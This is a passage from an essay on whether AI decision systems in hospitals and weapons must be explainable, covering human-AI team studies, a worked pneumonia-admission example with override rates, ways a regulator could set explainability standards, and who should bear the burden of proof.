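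Buijsman objects that a model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% with advice from an 86% accurate system, because they kept their first answer in 72% of their disagreements with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, and put in less effort with the better system. Neither group was making medical decisions, so the effects may differ in size in a hospital, but a hospital cannot assume that a more accurate model will produce better care.

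Explanations might help people judge when to follow the software's advice, although Buijsman accepts that the common methods have done little to help with this so far. He would rather change what the software does. One system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to order next, so the doctor can use the results to explain the final diagnosis. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. These designs are good where a later test exists, but less helpful in a crowded emergency department or for a drone operator with seconds to decide.

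### Whether people are owed reasons

Some philosophers argue that good results are not enough, because hospitals and governments hold power over people and may use it only for reasons those people could accept as legitimate. When a doctor reasons badly, courts and complaints procedures can examine the decision and supply better reasons. If nobody can explain a model's decision, these institutions have no reasoning to examine.

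Others reply that institutions can justify using a tool without explaining each output. A patient can learn what the trials showed, why the regulator approved the software and why the hospital bought it. This argument is persuasive for lower-risk tools that have passed strict reviews, but less so for a family whose relative died because someone mistyped a blood pressure, since the trial results contain nothing about that error. Buijsman also distinguishes challenging a system from challenging an individual decision. The hospital can give the family much of what they need by rerunning the case with the correct blood pressure.

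Public opinion on whether accuracy matters more than explainability seems to depend on the setting. In 2021, researchers at the University of Manchester reported on two British citizens' juries of 18 people each, which spent five days comparing AI systems that differed in the two qualities. The jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical scenarios but gave explanation equal or greater weight in hiring and criminal justice. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, and none of the scenarios involved weapons, whose victims usually have no say in the rules.

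### Two invented systems

In an example with invented systems and figures, a hospital is choosing between a points score and a neural network to advise whether to admit pneumonia patients. Out of every 1,000 patients who would die if they went home, the score advises sending home 60 and the network 40.

If staff always follow the advice, the network saves 20 more lives. But staff can read the score and may notice when it goes wrong. Let *c* be the share of its misses that they catch, and suppose for now that they catch none of the network's:

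- deaths with the score: 60 × (1 − *c*)
- deaths with the network: 40

The two are equal when *c* is one third. If staff catch half of the score's misses, 30 patients die instead of 40, so the less accurate model is safer.

Staff who overrule software will sometimes overrule it when it is right. The score correctly advises admitting 940 of the 1,000 patients. If staff wrongly send home a share *w* of them, deaths with the score rise by 940 × *w*, and the score is safer only if

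*c* > 1/3 + 15.7*w*

| Correct advice wrongly overruled (*w*) | Extra deaths | Share of misses staff must catch (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 33% |
| 1% | 9.4 | 49% |
| 2% | 18.8 | 65% |
| 3% | 28.2 | 80% |
| 4% | 37.6 | 96% |
| 5% | 47.0 | impossible |

Even a small rate of wrong overrides does a lot of damage, because the score is right far more often than it is wrong. At a 5% rate, wrong overrides alone kill more patients than the network misses.

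Real staff would also examine the network's patients and sometimes disagree with it. Suppose they catch 10% of its misses and wrongly overrule 1% of its correct advice to admit. Deaths with the network are then 36 + 9.6 = 45.6. For the score to be safer, staff would need to catch about 40% of the score's misses if they also wrongly overrule 1% of its correct advice. Wrong overrides barely affect the comparison when they are equally common with both systems, but the rates may differ, so the hospital has to measure both *c* and *w* for each system.

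The hospital should not assume that *c* is high because the score is readable. In the apartment-price experiment, people who saw a model's weights were worse at correcting an absurd price. To show with 95% confidence that staff catch more than a third of the score's misses, the hospital could plant 30 misses, and staff would have to catch at least 15. If the threshold is 49%, they would have to catch 20. Showing with the same confidence that *w* is below 1% takes more cases, because staff would have to review 299 correct pieces of advice and overrule none.

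The four rules give different verdicts on these systems:

| Rule | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Use only interpretable models | The score, on a strict reading. Rudin's first proposal would allow the network because it is more accurate. | A score that misses only 40 |
| Ask what people ask of human experts | Both pass if they outperform doctors working alone and can answer the questions the law would ask a doctor | Evidence that the network's stated reasons are false |
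| Ask for more where mistakes are worse | The score, because death is irreversible, though the rule does not say how to count the network's 20 extra survivors | Using the software only to pick patients for a second check |
| Validate and justify | Whichever loses fewer patients in a trial with staff, if the hospital can defend who benefits | The measured values of *c* and *w* |

If staff catch half of the score's misses and make no wrong overrides, every rule permits the score, and the trial results also favour it. The decision is harder if they catch only 20%, because 48 patients then die with the score, compared with 40 with the network. A hospital that insists on a readable model would therefore accept eight more deaths.

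It might still have a good reason. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the network contains a fault like the asthma rule, which the trial did not reveal and which would cause another 100 deaths before anyone noticed. The expected number of deaths from the fault is then 10, which is more than the eight. If further tests reduced that chance to one in fifty, the expected number would fall to two and the network would be the better choice. Nobody can know these chances precisely, but the hospital should state its estimate, because the decision depends on it.

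The hospital could also run both systems and admit every patient whom either one would admit. It would then miss only the patients whom both systems miss, which is at most 40. This would fill more beds, and in a full hospital an unnecessary admission can take a bed from another patient. The calculation above leaves out that harm.

An assessor can't do the same sum for a weapon by adding all its errors together. Soldiers may die when the imaginary drone misses a missile launcher, and civilians die when it strikes a bus. The law protects civilians from attack even if a less careful weapon would save more lives overall. The assessor would therefore need a separate limit for each error, and would have to test whether the weapon stays within both limits when an enemy tries to cause those errors. Even if Wood is right that explanations do little to help operators, reviewers would still need them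 to find hidden faults.

### Three forms for a common standard

A regulator could write one standard for every model class as a single number, a list of permitted classes, or a claim that every maker has to prove.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a system to be explainable some proportion of the time. For example, explanations might have to match the model in 95% of cases. Makers could easily game a single number like this. Suppose 40 in every 1,000 patients have asthma, and an explanation that never mentions asthma is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else. It would score 96% and pass, while hiding the fault that matters most. A maker could also raise the score by adding easy cases to the test.

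The number would also mean different things for different classes of model. A points score gets 100% automatically, however absurd its points are. A language model's result depends heavily on how the examiner decides whether a text mentions the real cause. A regulator could reduce these problems by choosing the cases and setting a separate mark for each group of patients, but there would then no longer be a single number.

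**A list of permitted classes** would let makers stretch the definitions, besides allowing trees that nobody can follow. Hall and colleagues count "explainable neural networks" as interpretable, along with boosted trees under a constraint, such as a rule that the predicted risk must never fall as a chosen input rises. That constraint rules out one kind of absurd result, but the model can still contain hundreds of trees that nobody can read together. A company could add one constraint to a black box and claim a place on the list.

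**One claim for every maker to prove.** The regulator would write the claim, and each maker would support it with evidence that suits its model. For the pneumonia systems, it might be:

> Under normal ward conditions, staff who use this system lose no more patients than staff who use the best available alternative. Whenever a listed factor changes the advice, the on-screen explanation names that factor and the direction of its effect.

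Every maker would need a trial with staff to support the first sentence. The evidence for the second would depend on the class:

| Model class | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | The tree, with unnecessary conditions removed from the reasons on the screen |
| Linear score | The full list of points and the source of every input |
| Tree ensemble | A complete check by computer if the ensemble is small, and otherwise reruns with one factor changed |
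| Neural network | Reruns of real records with one factor changed, reported separately for each patient group |
| Language model | Reruns with changed facts and reworded notes, scored on the text that staff see |

The regulator would still need numbers, but could base them on the potential harm. If the explanation has to name the factor at least 95% of the time, 59 correct explanations out of 59 would show this with 95% confidence. A factor that could lead to many deaths might need a stricter pass mark.

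Makers would try to game this form too. They could ask for a vague claim such as "the explanation supports understanding", leave an awkward factor off the list, or repeat a test until they passed and report only the last attempt. The regulator should therefore write the claim and the list of factors before seeing the product, and require makers to register each test in advance. Independent assessors should choose the cases, and the regulator should require new evidence for each new version of the model.

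This form takes more expert work than the other two, and assessors may disagree about whether some evidence is good enough. It is still the best of the three, because every maker must show the same thing and a readable model isn't assumed to be safe. Its main weakness is that it can miss a factor nobody thought to list. Caruana's team found the asthma rule because they could read the model, so a regulator could ask for fewer reruns when doctors have read and questioned the whole model.

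### Who should carry the burden of proof

Before a system goes on sale, its maker should have to prove that the system's decisions can be explained well enough, because the maker has the model and the training data and earns the profits. Rudin points out that companies can profit from a black box without being responsible for the quality of individual predictions, so they have too little reason to be careful. Her first proposal would require them to show that no equally good readable model exists. Nobody can prove that, so a regulator could instead require a serious attempt to build such a model by a team the maker does not control.

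The hospital should have to show that its own staff use the system safely, because *c* and *w* depend on training, workload and the time of night, which the maker cannot measure remotely.

After a death, the family should not have to prove what happened inside the model. American law usually requires a complainant to present some evidence of wrongdoing before the other side has to explain itself. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe exceptions that would suit an opaque model better. In some discrimination cases, statistics about outcomes are enough to make the decision-maker give an explanation. Courts can also draw conclusions against a party that fails to provide information it could have provided. A family could be required to show only that the system advised sending the patient home and that the patient then died of the illness. The hospital and the maker would then have to produce the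 saved inputs and the exact version of the model, and rerun the case. If they had not kept the inputs or that version, the court could assume that the missing evidence would have counted against them.

A simpler option is strict liability, under which the maker pays for harm from a faulty design and nobody has to show how the maker made its design decisions. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel favour this as an incentive to test thoroughly. Strict liability compensates the family but does not by itself establish whether the next patient is in danger, so the maker should still have to investigate.

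Small companies may be unable to afford the trials needed to meet a heavy burden of proof, and Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel suggest public funding for shared test data and computing power. Delay can also lead to avoidable deaths if the new system really would save 20 more patients in every 1,000. While the maker gathers evidence, a hospital could run the system in the background and compare its advice with what happened to patients, without letting it influence their care.

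For weapons, the armed forces must bear the burden of proof before they use the system. Victims can rarely sue the state that attacked them, and the evidence may be classified or destroyed in the strike. If a military cannot show what its weapon will strike and how the military knows this, it should not be allowed to count the absence of proven mistakes in its favour.
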